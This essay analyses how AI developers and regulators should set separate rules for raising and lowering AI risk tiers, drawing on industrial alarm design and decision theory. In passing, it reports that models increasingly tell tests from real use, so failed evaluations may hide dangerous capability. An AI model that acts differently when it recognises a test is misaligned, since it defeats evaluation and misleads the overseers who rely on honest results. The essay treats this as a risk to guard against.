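# Asymmetric rules for raising and lowering AI risk tiers

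## What is a risk tier, and why might the way down differ from the way up?

A risk tier is one of a ranked set of risk levels, each with its own required safeguards. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes work in tiers, governments have published tiers of terrorist threat, and since September 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have been writing tiers for those models. Safeguards take time and money and cause inconvenience, so a tiered system reserves the heaviest ones for the cases that seem to need them. The system needs one rule for moving a case up and another for moving it down, but the people who write these rules tend to focus on the first. In the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, for example, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask each developer to describe the safeguards it would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached",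 but their list of what a developer must write down has no entry for leaving a tier.

### Tiers, thresholds and readings

The AI company Anthropic calls its tiers AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under ASL-2, it trains models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it defends the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 has stricter safeguards, which Anthropic described when it first used the level in May 2025. Separate AI classifiers check what users type and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Outside testers can earn rewards for finding ways around the classifiers. More than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems, protect the weights, mainly from sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

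A threshold is the value or description that calls for a higher tier when reached. AI developers mostly use descriptions of what a model can do, known as capability thresholds. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found them in nine of the twelve company policies it compared for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold behind ASL-3 covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect.

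We can only estimate whether a given model fits that description. A reading is one such estimate, for example the result of one round of evaluations, and near a threshold readings can remain inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity" when explaining a rewrite of its policy. Its models now pass most of the quick, easy-to-run biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

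Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3. The company had not determined that the model needed the stronger protections but applied them as a precaution, while releasing a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. Under this cannot-rule-out standard, a developer raises a model's tier because the model might have reached a threshold, without showing that it has. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies did this in 2025, adding safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, but its announcement included no score, date or procedure for doing so.

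### Kinds of asymmetry

Hysteresis means that the present state depends on the past, so the same reading can go with different tiers. For example, suppose a thermostat switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees, the heating is on if the room has been warming up and off if it has been cooling down.

A tier system acquires hysteresis when its authors write one rule for going up and another for coming down. The two rules can differ in at least seven respects:

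- The value required. A model might enter a tier at a test score of 70 and leave it only at 60 or below.
- The time required. Under the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 52* page reproduces, a developer has two weeks to report that its model meets the condition for "systemic risk", but if the Commission itself designated the model, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.
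- The burden of proof. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model qualified for the lower standard only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so doubt counted in favour of the higher one.
- Who may decide. The head of a testing team might be free to raise a tier alone, while lowering it takes a vote of the board.
- Whether the move is automatic. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes rules on the model of bank regulation, under which controls could tighten as soon as a model crosses a pre-declared danger line but would otherwise follow slower, backward-looking measures.
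- How many steps a single decision may take. One alarming reading might send a model from the lowest tier straight to the highest, while each later review can bring it down by only one.
- What happens if nobody acts. A raised tier may latch, which means that it stays up until a person resets it, or it may carry an expiry default and lapse on a set date unless someone renews it with reasons.

A rule doesn't have to make every part of lowering a tier harder than raising it. If a tier expires by default, for example, lowering it is easier. Mehta wants controls that can tighten fast, but also sunset clauses that would force legislators to reauthorise the whole oversight scheme periodically.

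Asymmetry is also different from caution. If a company sets its threshold well below the level it fears, models enter the higher tier sooner and stay there longer, but a reading that fluctuates around that single threshold will still flip the tier. To prevent this, the company needs either a delay before the tier changes or separate thresholds for raising and lowering it. Engineers who design industrial alarms call the gap between two such thresholds a deadband.

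### Grounds for lowering a tier

Four kinds of change can justify a lower tier, and each calls for different evidence.

The simplest reason to lower a tier is better evidence about the same model. A developer that raised a tier out of doubt may later run a longer study or a harder test and find that the model falls short of the threshold. Anthropic considered this possibility for Claude Opus 4. Under the cannot-rule-out standard, a tier raised because of doubt ought to come down when the doubt is resolved, but further testing may not resolve it. In a February 2026 note about a different threshold, for models that automate AI research, Anthropic (2026) reported that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like.

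A developer can also change the model, but how much this reduces the risk depends on how deep the change goes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts filtering hazardous material out of training data among the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. (A user can still give such a model the missing information, for instance through a search tool.) It considers "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, much less reliable. Unlearning tends to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and researchers have broken leading methods by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples. Two altered models can therefore get the same low score on a test of dangerous capabilities but deserve different tiers. Filtering also happens before training, so it produces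 a new model and leaves the old one as dangerous as it was.

The outside world may become safer while the model stays the same. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) distinguishes between reducing the harm that a successful attack does and reducing an attacker's chance of success. If software firms find and patch flaws faster, a model that is good at exploiting those flaws is less useful to a criminal. Compulsory screening of DNA orders would do something similar in biology. Tse and colleagues make the threshold itself depend on society's resilience. In their definition, a model crosses the threshold when its abilities, the people who can access it and the settings in which it runs together outpace what society can absorb, so the same ability can be above the threshold at one time and below it at another. Resilience can decline again, though, and a patch protects only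 the people who install it.

A similar argument, easily confused with this one, concerns marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds beyond what other available systems already pose. When rivals release equally capable models, the first model's marginal risk falls, but the world is no safer and probably less safe.

Lastly, the threshold may move. In July 2025 the EU's threshold for systemic risk was 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the figure might change. Anthropic has changed several of its own thresholds. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to replicate itself autonomously as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards and made it a "checkpoint" for more testing, having concluded that the ability, at the level it first had in mind,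 did not warrant ASL-3. It revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in July. Such corrections may be sound, because first attempts at setting a threshold will sometimes be wrong. But moving a threshold requires no new fact about the model or the world's defences, so it is the easiest justification to use when a tier becomes inconvenient.

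### What falls when a tier comes down

Floods and epidemics subside, but a trained model's underlying ability stays the same as long as nobody alters its weights. Usually, only people's estimate of that ability or the harm it could do goes down. A waiting period borrowed from a field where the hazard itself subsides is therefore useful for AI only if somebody spends it gathering evidence or strengthening defences.

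Users tend to get more out of an unchanged model over time, as they find better prompts, connect it to better tools and give it more computing power to work through a problem. Samwald and colleagues therefore want developers to consider the surrounding software and the available computing power when they assess a model's risks.

A low test result is also generally weaker evidence than a high one. A model that completes a dangerous task in a realistic test has shown that it can do the task. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have recognised the test, or the testers may have run the test badly. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. The weakness of low results is a reason to require more of them before lowering a tier. High results can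 be weak evidence too. For example, high scores on Anthropic's quick biology tests prove rather little about what a novice could do in a laboratory.

Some mistakes in lowering a tier also cannot be undone. A company can switch a classifier back on, but it cannot recover stolen weights, and Tse and colleagues stress that a developer who has published a model's weights cannot take them back. But staying at a higher tier has drawbacks too. Anthropic acknowledges that its ASL-3 classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes interfere with legitimate requests, and honest biologists have to put up with that interference for as long as the tier lasts.

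### Three ways to fail

Oscillation is the repeated raising and lowering of a tier because readings hover near a threshold. Lock-in occurs when a raised tier stays in force after its justification has gone. Gaming means meeting the letter of an exit criterion without the reduction in risk it is supposed to show. Rule-writers want to avoid all three, but the remedies interfere with one another.

If a model's true level on some scale is 66 and any reading can miss by up to 5 points, its readings will fall between 61 and 71. With a single threshold at 70, an unlucky reading raises the tier and the next ordinary one lowers it. Setting the exit value at 60 stops the flipping, but then a single reading of 71 keeps the model in the higher tier permanently, because no later reading can get down to 60. An expiry default would release the model, but the next reading of 71 would raise it again, so the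 tier would keep going up and down at a pace set by the expiry dates.

Exit criteria pose a similar problem. Precise, published criteria protect well against lock-in because a developer knows what it has to show. But the developer may then find an easier way to produce the required result than making the model safer. Vague criteria are harder to game, but they leave the decision to people who may be more comfortable never lowering the tier.

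Mehta prefers thresholds that move with the state of the industry, because fixed ones invite strategic behaviour, as they did in banking, and developers would find it harder to time their releases around a moving threshold. Mehta may well be right about gaming, but a moving threshold can also change the tier of a model that has not changed, which is another source of oscillation. Mehta also argues that rules that visibly relax in quiet periods will survive changes of government better than rules that only tighten. This is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with bank regulation, and nobody has tried the scheme on AI.

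Lock-in can encourage developers to game the rules for entering a tier as well as those for leaving it. A developer that expects never to leave a tier has more reason to avoid entering it, by testing less thoroughly or by keeping a model's scores just under the threshold. Mehta raises a related worry, that companies may conceal their progress towards a milestone that triggers stricter rules. A very demanding rule for lowering a model's tier may therefore make developers less candid about results that should raise it.

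## How do industrial alarms avoid both flickering and sticking?

Refineries, power stations and waterworks have alarms that tell an operator when something needs fixing. In the most common design, a computer raises an alarm whenever a measured value, such as a temperature, passes a fixed limit. If the value hovers near the limit, the alarm flickers. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2015) describes a power plant in Shandong, China, whose alarm had a limit of 8 degrees for the difference between the highest and lowest readings of 54 temperature sensors. In one hour, sensor noise raised the alarm 105 times, and no alarm lasted longer than two readings, which the plant took every second.

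Engineers say an alarm is chattering when it flickers on and off, and stale when it has stayed on for more than 24 hours. Operators learn to ignore a system that produces either kind. Dunn and Sands write in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems* that an operator who acknowledges an alarm with his or her back to the console is probably dealing with a chattering one. Wang and colleagues quote one estimate that chattering accounts for 10% to 60% of all alarms, and another, based on 75 alarm systems, that puts the average above 70%.

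The International Society of Automation (ISA) published its alarm standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and updated it in 2016. ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) is a companion report on choosing settings such as deadbands and delays. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes a sister standard, IEC 62682, and the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association publishes an older guide, EEMUA 191. Wang and colleagues complain that such documents describe how well an alarm system should perform but not how to achieve it. Much of the practical advice comes from equipment makers, consultants and academic engineers.

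### Separate limits for raising and clearing

A deadband separates the limit that raises an alarm from the limit that clears it. Suppose an alarm has a limit of 60 and a deadband of 2. A reading above 60 raises the alarm and a reading below 58 clears it. In between, the alarm stays as it was, so small fluctuations don't switch it on and off repeatedly. Electronics engineers have used the same arrangement since the 1930s in the Schmitt trigger, a circuit that turns a noisy voltage into a clean on-off signal. Musa notes in *Why should I use an alarm deadband* that ISA-18.2 requires control systems to offer deadbands. Even so, almost every system has hundreds of sensors with a deadband of zero, according to *Taming the wild alarm system*, a blog series by Octave, which sells alarm software.

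Engineers usually start from a rule of thumb and then adjust it to the signal. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) gives these starting points and credits them to ISA-18.2:

| Measurement | Delay, on or off (seconds) | Deadband (share of range) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 60 | 1% |
| Level | 60 | 5% |
| Pressure | 15 | 2% |
| Flow | 15 | 5% |

Sources disagree about the deadband for level, the height of the liquid in a tank. Naghoosi (2011), in *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering*, gives 5% as the recommendation of both ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, and Octave also suggests 5%. Musa gives 2% and credits it to EEMUA 191. More sources support 5%, but both figures are only first guesses, because the right deadband depends on how noisy the signal is.

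A worked example in ISA's *AutoQuiz*, which takes its questions from a certification programme for automation engineers, uses a pressure gauge with a range of 0 to 100 psi (pounds per square inch). The normal pressure is 50, the alarm limit is 60, and the noise is a little under 2. A deadband of 1% would clear the alarm at 59, but the noise is larger than the deadband, so the alarm could chatter when the pressure is near the limit. A deadband of 10% would clear the alarm only below 50, the normal pressure, so the alarm would stay on if the plant recovered and settled at 52. A deadband of 5% would clear it at 55, but this is more than twice the noise and covers half the distance between the limit and normal operation. ISA chooses 2% because it is just wider than the noise.

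These percentages can mislead because they depend on the range. City of Tulsa's *Alarm Standards* (2022), a manual for the city's water and sewer department, warns that a pump may operate between 0 and 100 psi while its gauge has a factory range of 0 to 500. An engineer who takes 2% of the gauge's range gets a deadband of 10 psi instead of 2, and a 10 psi deadband made the alarm stick in the quiz.

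A wide deadband keeps false alarms on for longer, even if they do eventually clear. Naghoosi gives a formula for the share of time an alarm is falsely on while the plant is running normally. It is p₁/(p₁ + p₂), where p₁ is the chance that a normal reading exceeds the raising limit and p₂ is the chance that it falls below the clearing limit. If p₁ is 5% and there is no deadband, p₂ is 95% and the alarm is falsely on 5% of the time. With the same p₁ but a clearing limit so low that p₂ is 20%, the alarm is falsely on 20% of the time, while new false alarms fall only from 4.75 to 4 per hundred readings.

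A deadband works well when a value hovers around the limit, but poorly against isolated spikes in a normal signal. If half of all readings are above the limit and half are below it, an alarm without a deadband comes on about once every four readings. If a deadband cuts the chance that a reading clears the alarm to 2%, the alarm comes on about once every 52 readings. Both calculations assume that errors in successive readings are independent.

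### Waiting before raising or clearing

An on-delay prevents alarms from isolated spikes by waiting until the value has stayed past the limit for a set time. OPC Foundation's *Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* describes a motor that briefly draws a large current whenever it starts. This surge is normal, but a current that stays high is a problem. With an on-delay slightly longer than the surge, the alarm sounds only if the current stays high. At the Shandong plant, requiring three consecutive readings above 8 degrees would have prevented all 105 alarms.

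With an off-delay, an alarm comes on as soon as the value crosses its limit, but stays on until the value has been back to normal for a set time. If the value crosses the limit again during that time, the operator sees one continuous alarm instead of two short ones. An off-delay doesn't prevent "fleeting" alarms, which come on briefly and don't repeat. As the City of Tulsa explains, only an on-delay can keep those from the operator. The city also tells its engineers to consider the deadband before adding either delay.

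Dunn and Sands report that a deadband of 1% or an off-delay of 5 seconds "dramatically reduces chattering", and that an off-delay of 60 seconds turns a cluster of chattering alarms into one. They give no before-and-after figures, and ISA's pressure example shows that 1% is too little for some signals. A 60-second off-delay works only if the repeats come less than a minute apart. It would not change the alarms from an oscillation that Wang and colleagues mention, which had a period of 43 minutes and arose because a control system kept switching on and off.

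Octave gives figures for a single alarm. Of its activations, 93% lasted 15 seconds or less and ended without any action by the operator. A 30-second on-delay would have removed more than 96% of the activations, and a 60-second off-delay about 72%. But the on-delay would also have held back every remaining activation by 30 seconds, including some that stayed valid for several minutes. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to other alarms, since Octave chose this one to illustrate its method. Siemens cites a broader study in which delays cut the number of alarms that operators had to handle by 45% to 90%, but the plants in that study changed other settings at the same time.

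On-delays remove more alarms than off-delays, but Octave recommends them much more sparingly. Its default on-delay is zero, and it would add one only to solve a specific problem. For third-priority alarms, it then suggests starting at 10 to 15 seconds for flow and pressure and 20 to 30 seconds for temperature. It accepts wider use of off-delays at that priority, with 15 seconds for flow and pressure and 30 to 60 seconds for level and temperature. For the two more urgent priorities, it recommends that engineers judge both delays case by case.

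Octave treats the two delays differently because a late alarm leaves the operator less time to respond, while a late all-clear means that an operator who has fixed the problem keeps seeing the alarm for a minute or so, and can usually check the measured value in the meantime. Siemens lists the same starting values for both delays, but Octave's advice makes more sense wherever a slow response is dangerous.

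### What a delay costs when the danger is real

Engineers can also express an on-delay as a number of readings, so that the alarm comes on only when n readings in a row exceed the limit. If each reading exceeds the limit with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of readings until this happens is

(1 − pⁿ) / (pⁿ(1 − p)).

To see why, suppose it takes E readings on average to get n − 1 in a row. The next reading completes the run with probability p, and otherwise the count returns to zero. The average for n in a row is therefore (E + 1)/p. A run of one takes 1/p readings on average, and repeating the step from there gives the formula.

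Suppose noise pushes 5% of normal readings over the limit, while 90% of readings exceed it after a clear fault and 50% after a borderline one.

| Readings required in a row | Average readings until a false alarm | Average readings to detect a clear fault | Average readings to detect a borderline fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 420 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 3 | 8,420 | 3.7 | 14 |

Requiring three readings instead of one to trigger an alarm makes false alarms about 420 times rarer. It delays the detection of a clear fault by fewer than three readings, but the delay for a borderline fault is 12 readings. That is 12 seconds for a plant that takes a reading every second, but three years if readings are quarterly, which is a reason for caution about using the rule for AI evaluations that happen a few times a year.

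The formula also works for off-delays. Suppose that during a real fault 10% of readings fall below the limit by chance. An alarm that clears after one such reading will wrongly clear after 10 readings on average, while one that needs three in a row will last for 1,110. Once the fault has gone and 95% of readings are normal, the stricter rule delays clearing by only about two readings, taking 3.3 on average instead of 1.1.

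All these figures hold only if the errors are independent. If a gauge always reads 5 degrees too high, three wrong readings in a row are no stronger evidence than one, so waiting for more of them only adds delay.

In *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, Adnan, Izadi and Chen make the same assumption but model the whole cycle of raising and clearing an alarm. They use a Markov chain, which is a set of states in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the present one. The states are "no alarm", "alarm" and the partial counts between them, such as two of the three readings needed. A fault changes the probabilities, and the model gives the number of readings that pass before the alarm comes on.

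In the main example, readings average 0 in normal operation and 2 during a fault, and the alarm limit is 0.67. The alarm comes on after a set number of consecutive readings above the limit and clears after the same number below it. Raising that number from one to four cuts both the false-alarm rate and the missed-alarm rate from 25% to 2.6%, but it increases the average delay in detecting a fault from 0.2 readings to 5. Requiring five readings cuts both error rates to 1% and increases the delay to 7.7 readings.

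The delays in this example are probably too short. The missed-alarm rates fit faulty readings with a standard deviation of 2, but the delays fit a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the delays were also calculated with 2, the average delay for a run of four readings would be about 7, more than the maximum of 6 that Adnan and colleagues set for their design. Even with this correction, longer runs mean fewer errors and slower detection.

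Engineers can make an alarm harder to clear without making it slower to start. Adnan and colleagues also write that deadbands delay detection, but by their own formula, a deadband that only lowers the clearing limit does not. The raising limit stays the same, so a new fault raises the alarm as fast as before, or slightly faster on average because a false alarm may already be on. A deadband slows detection only if the engineer creates it by moving the raising limit up.

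Other researchers try to fit the settings to each signal. Naghoosi argues that using one rule for every variable doesn't always give the best result, and calculates limits and deadbands from a variable's own past readings. Naghoosi also describes a method by Hugo in which a model predicts the next values and the engineer makes the deadband wide enough to contain the expected noise. The method recalculates the deadband whenever an alarm occurs, so the deadband can adjust as the signal's noise changes.

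### Alarms that wait for a person

Deadbands and delays let an alarm end automatically, whereas a latching alarm stays on until a person resets it. *On the use of delay timers and latches for efficient alarm design* (Kondaveeti, Izadi and colleagues, 2011) reports that process plants often use latches.

Resetting an alarm is different from acknowledging it. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2010), an earlier version of the white paper, lists separate displays for a latched alarm before and after the operator acknowledges it. Acknowledging it stops the sound and the blinking, but the colour and symbol remain. The operator has confirmed seeing the alarm but has not declared the problem over. A latched alarm cannot chatter, but it will stick if nobody resets it.

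ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) notes that, because of deadbands, delays and latching, an alarm can be active when its condition is false or inactive when its condition is true. Some systems have a re-alarm time to stop operators from forgetting an active alarm. The OPC Foundation explains that an alarm still active after that time returns to unacknowledged, as if it had just occurred, so somebody has to look at it again.

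Operators sometimes need to silence an alarm they cannot fix at once. Shelving hides it for a limited time, after which it reappears. Siemens adds that the system must show a list of all shelved alarms, and its own software lets the operator enter a reason. Shelving can also be automatic. Honeywell's *Synopsis* mentions that National Power, a British electricity company, automatically shelved an alarm on its tenth occurrence in five minutes.

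Dunn and Sands contrast shelving an alarm with taking it out of service, for instance because its sensor is broken. Software restores a shelved alarm, but an alarm taken out of service returns only through an administrative procedure and can stay suppressed for years while nobody repairs the sensor. Operators can also keep an alarm suppressed by shelving it again and again, so Dunn and Sands want plants to track which alarms operators shelve most and review whether those alarms need changing.

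Shelving is an expiry default in reverse: if nobody acts, the alarm comes back, so forgetfulness restores the protection instead of removing it.

### Counting both failures

Plants can measure chattering and stale alarms separately. For chattering, Dunn and Sands count how often an alarm comes on twice within a set interval, usually 60 seconds. Some plants have reported more than 100,000 such repeats a day. Octave instead defines a chattering alarm as one that comes on and clears at least three times within a minute. Naghoosi uses an index that averages 1/r over all repeats, where r is the number of seconds since the alarm last came on, so an alarm that comes on every second scores 1 and one that comes on every ten seconds scores 0.1.

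The 60-second count can miss noisy sensors. If a plant gives every alarm an off-delay of 60 seconds, any two alarms less than a minute apart will merge into one, and the plant will score zero. Its operators will see fewer alarms, but its sensors may be as noisy as before.

Stale alarms are those that have been on for more than 24 hours. The oldest that Dunn and Sands have heard of had been on for 13 years. Counting stale alarms helps guard against overcorrecting for chattering, since a deadband that is too wide can leave an alarm on after the process has returned to normal, as the City of Tulsa warns. But the count catches only the worst cases, because an alarm that sticks for 20 hours every day is never included.

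Plants also track the total number of alarms. Dunn and Sands say that fewer than six an hour per operator is very likely to be acceptable and that about 12 an hour is the most an operator can manage, though they admit that not everyone agrees with these numbers. The power unit in Shandong averaged 119 every ten minutes, or 714 an hour.

Many stale alarms stay on because the condition that raises them is still true, even though it no longer calls for a response. A better deadband or delay wouldn't clear them. In one survey that Dunn and Sands cite, about 30% of stale alarms concerned equipment that was off because nobody needed it at the time. For example, an alarm that a pump isn't running stays on even when the operators have stopped the pump on purpose. Other stale alarms belong to equipment that the plant removed years ago.

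One solution is to make the alarm depend on the state of the equipment, so that a stopped pump raises an alarm only if it is supposed to be running. Another is to review every alarm and remove those that require no action. According to Dunn and Sands, it is not uncommon for such a review to remove half of them. But Siemens observes that engineers are often afraid to delete an old alarm because somebody "obviously" put it there for a reason. It therefore recommends a database that records each alarm's cause, the consequence of ignoring it and the response it requires, so that years later people can find out why the alarm exists and decide whether they still need it.

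## When does decision theory favour two thresholds over one?

A plant engineer adds a deadband because a flickering alarm distracts the operator. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a more general way to decide whether a tier needs two thresholds and how far apart they should be. The answer depends on the losses from being in the wrong tier, the losses from moving between tiers, and whether a move can be undone.

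### Caution alone gives one threshold

Suppose an AI model is either dangerous or safe, and nobody is sure which. In each period, say a quarter, keeping a dangerous model in the lower tier costs Cu (under-protection) and keeping a safe model in the higher tier costs Co (over-protection). If the probability of danger is p, the lower tier costs p × Cu on average and the higher tier costs (1 − p) × Co. The higher tier is the cheaper choice whenever

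p > Co / (Co + Cu).

With Cu = 20 and Co = 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. This rule is cautious because it requires the heavier safeguards even when the model is probably safe. The same threshold applies to lowering the tier. At 4.7%, the lower tier has the lower expected loss, whichever tier the model was in last quarter. Raising Cu to 200 moves the threshold to about 0.5%, but there is still only one threshold.

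A model whose estimated probability fluctuates between 4% and 6% will keep changing tier under this rule. This does no harm in the calculation, which treats changing tier as free. *Consumption and Investment with Multiple Job-Switching Opportunities* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a worker can change jobs at no cost. When two jobs are about equally good, the worker may have to switch infinitely many times to always hold the better one.

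### Switching costs open a gap

In practice, a company that raises a tier has to install and test new safeguards, and one that lowers a tier has to review the evidence and reconfigure its systems. Suppose each switch costs 5 and the decision holds for ten periods. Raising the tier is worthwhile if it saves more than 5 over that time:

10 × (20p − (1 − p)) > 5, so p > 1.5/21, or about 7.1%.

Lowering it is worthwhile if

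10 × ((1 − p) − 20p) > 5, so p < 0.5/21, or about 2.4%.

If the probability that a model needs the higher tier is between 2.4% and 7.1%, the model should stay in its current tier. More generally, if each switch costs K and the decision holds for N periods, the threshold for raising the tier is (Co + K/N)/(Co + Cu) and the threshold for lowering it is (Co − K/N)/(Co + Cu).

If K reaches 10 in this example, the lower threshold falls to zero. Ten periods of needless protection cost at most 10, so ending them is never worth the cost of the change and the tier never comes down. Xia and Yao (2026), in *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process*, analyse a similar choice between two levels of advertising, where the higher level costs more to run and each change has a fixed cost. Depending on the numbers, the best policy has two thresholds, allows switching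 in one direction only, or picks one level and keeps it. Moving down saves the firm at most the extra cost of running the higher level for ever, so it should never move down if the change costs more than that. Lock-in can therefore be a rational response to a costly exit procedure, and the remedy in that case is to reduce the procedure's cost.

Switching costs also delay the move up, raising its threshold from 4.8% to 7.1% in the example. *Real Option AI* (2025), which models how a developer releases an AI system in steps, similarly finds that when intervening has a higher fixed cost, the developer tolerates worse performance or more misalignment before acting. So switching costs justify being slow in both directions, and raising quickly but lowering slowly needs a different justification.

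### How wide should the gap be?

The ten-period sum is too simple because it assumes that the probability stays the same and that nobody reconsiders during those ten periods. *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (de Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues, 2012) examines the same shortcut in finance. The trader in the paper always holds the largest permitted bet on either a price rise or a fall, and pays to switch. Comparing the expected gain with the cost of the trade gives the right answer only at the last opportunity to trade. Before that, waiting for a stronger signal is usually better, because a weak one may reverse before the trade has covered its cost.

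The classic treatment is *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, by the economist Avinash Dixit (1989). It considers a firm that can start or stop production, paying a cost each time, while the price of its product follows a random walk. Under a simple accounting rule, the firm would start once the price covered the variable cost plus interest on the entry cost, and stop once the price fell below the variable cost minus interest on the exit cost. These two prices correspond to the 7.1% and 2.4% above. Dixit shows that the best entry price is higher than the accounting rule's and the best exit price is lower. An idle firm has an option to start, and by starting it gives up the chance to see where the price goes next. An active firm likewise gives up something by stopping. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) adds that real firms behave this way, staying in business for long periods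 while making operating losses.

A short calculation shows how the gap depends on the switching cost. Suppose the probability estimate moves in many small, unpredictable steps, and let σ be its typical change over a period. Place the two thresholds at a distance h above and below 4.8%. A larger h makes switches rarer, so their cost falls in proportion to Kσ²/(2h). But it also leaves the model in the wrong tier more often, and further from the point where the tiers are equally good, so the cost of mistakes grows in proportion to (Co + Cu)h²/6. The sum of the two is smallest when

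h³ = 3Kσ² / (2(Co + Cu)).

The gap therefore grows with the cube root of the switching cost. De Lataillade and colleagues find the same one-third power in some limits of their trading model. If σ is one percentage point, the two methods compare as follows:

| Cost of each switch | Ten-period sum: lower below, raise above | Cube-root formula: lower below, raise above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4%, 7.1% | 1.5%, 8.1% |
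| 0.5 | 4.5%, 5.0% | 3.2%, 6.3% |

Cutting the cost of a switch by 90% shrinks the gap between the two thresholds by 90% in the simple sum, but by only about half in the formula. A small cost therefore justifies a surprisingly wide gap. *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1991) derives explicit approximations that help explain why hysteresis matters even when a decision is only slightly costly to reverse.

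*Switching Cost Models as Hypothesis Tests* (Cohen, Henckel and colleagues, 2018) considers a person who incurs a fixed cost for revising a published estimate and a penalty that grows with the square of the estimate's error. The best band of inaction grows with the fourth root of the fixed cost, so the exponent isn't always one-third. This model may fit a ladder of many tiers better than a choice between two, because small errors on such a ladder do little harm.

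Cohen and colleagues also show that the band is equivalent to an ordinary statistical test, in which the person keeps the old estimate until the data reject it. In their simplest case, the person should revise the estimate once it is more than c standard errors from the current best one, where c = (2λ/Γ)^(1/4), λ is the cost of a revision and Γ sets the size of the penalty. By this formula, somebody who uses a 1% significance level instead of the usual 5% is acting as if revisions cost three times as much. The band narrows as evidence accumulates, halving in width when there is four times as much data. A fixed deadband, like those on most industrial alarms, would therefore be too wide for a model that had been tested extensively.

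Every raise is eventually followed by a lowering, so the cube-root formula depends only on the combined cost of the two. If raising is free and lowering costs 10, the thresholds are the same as if each cost 5. (This is only roughly true if future costs count for less than present ones.) A laborious procedure for lowering a tier is therefore also a reason to delay raising it, even for a decision-maker who is honest about the risk. To raise tiers promptly, a regime needs either low costs in both directions or a rule that compels raises.

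These results depend on how the uncertain quantity behaves. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* criticises earlier work for assuming simple random processes and warns that policy conclusions drawn from them may mislead, but finds that hysteresis can still occur under a broad class of assumptions. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, finds an exception to the usual pattern by modelling a research project with unpredictable results. The firm may do best to abandon the project earlier than the simple accountant would, sometimes while it still expects a profit. The theory gives good reason to expect a gap between the two thresholds where moves are costly. However, the figures in the table are only illustrations, and nobody knows Cu for an AI model well enough to set a threshold from it.

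### Unequal burdens of proof

Two thresholds can also arise from unequal tolerance for errors. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for deciding between two hypotheses as evidence comes in. After each reading, the tester calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be if the model were dangerous than if it were safe. The tester raises the tier if the ratio rises above an upper limit, lowers it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps testing.

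The limits follow from the error rates the rule-writer will accept. Suppose a safe model may have at most a 5% chance of ending up in the higher tier, and a dangerous model at most a 1% chance of ending up in the lower one. If A is the upper limit, results that lead to a raise must be at least A times as probable for a dangerous model as for a safe one. The chance of raising a dangerous model (99%) is therefore at least A times the chance of raising a safe one (5%), which puts A at about 0.99/0.05, or 20. By the same reasoning, the lower limit is about 0.01/0.95, or 1/95. The rule therefore raises the tier when the results are about 20 times as probable for a dangerous model as for a safe one, and lowers it when they are about 95 times as probable for a safe model as for a dangerous one.

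The difference is smaller than it looks, because each test result multiplies or divides the ratio. Suppose dangerous models score high on 80% of tests and safe ones on 20%. Each high score then multiplies the ratio by 4, and each low score divides it by 4. Raising the tier takes three more high scores than low ones, and lowering it takes four more low scores than high ones.

The quality of the test can matter more than the error rates. Suppose safe models complete a hard, realistic task only 2% of the time, while dangerous models fail it half the time, perhaps because the testers didn't find the right prompts. One success multiplies the ratio by 25, which is enough to raise the tier. A failure only about halves it, so lowering the tier takes seven failures in a row. Such a test would make lowering slower than raising even if the error rates were equal. As with alarm delays, the calculation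 assumes that results are independent, which they would not be if the model recognised the test.

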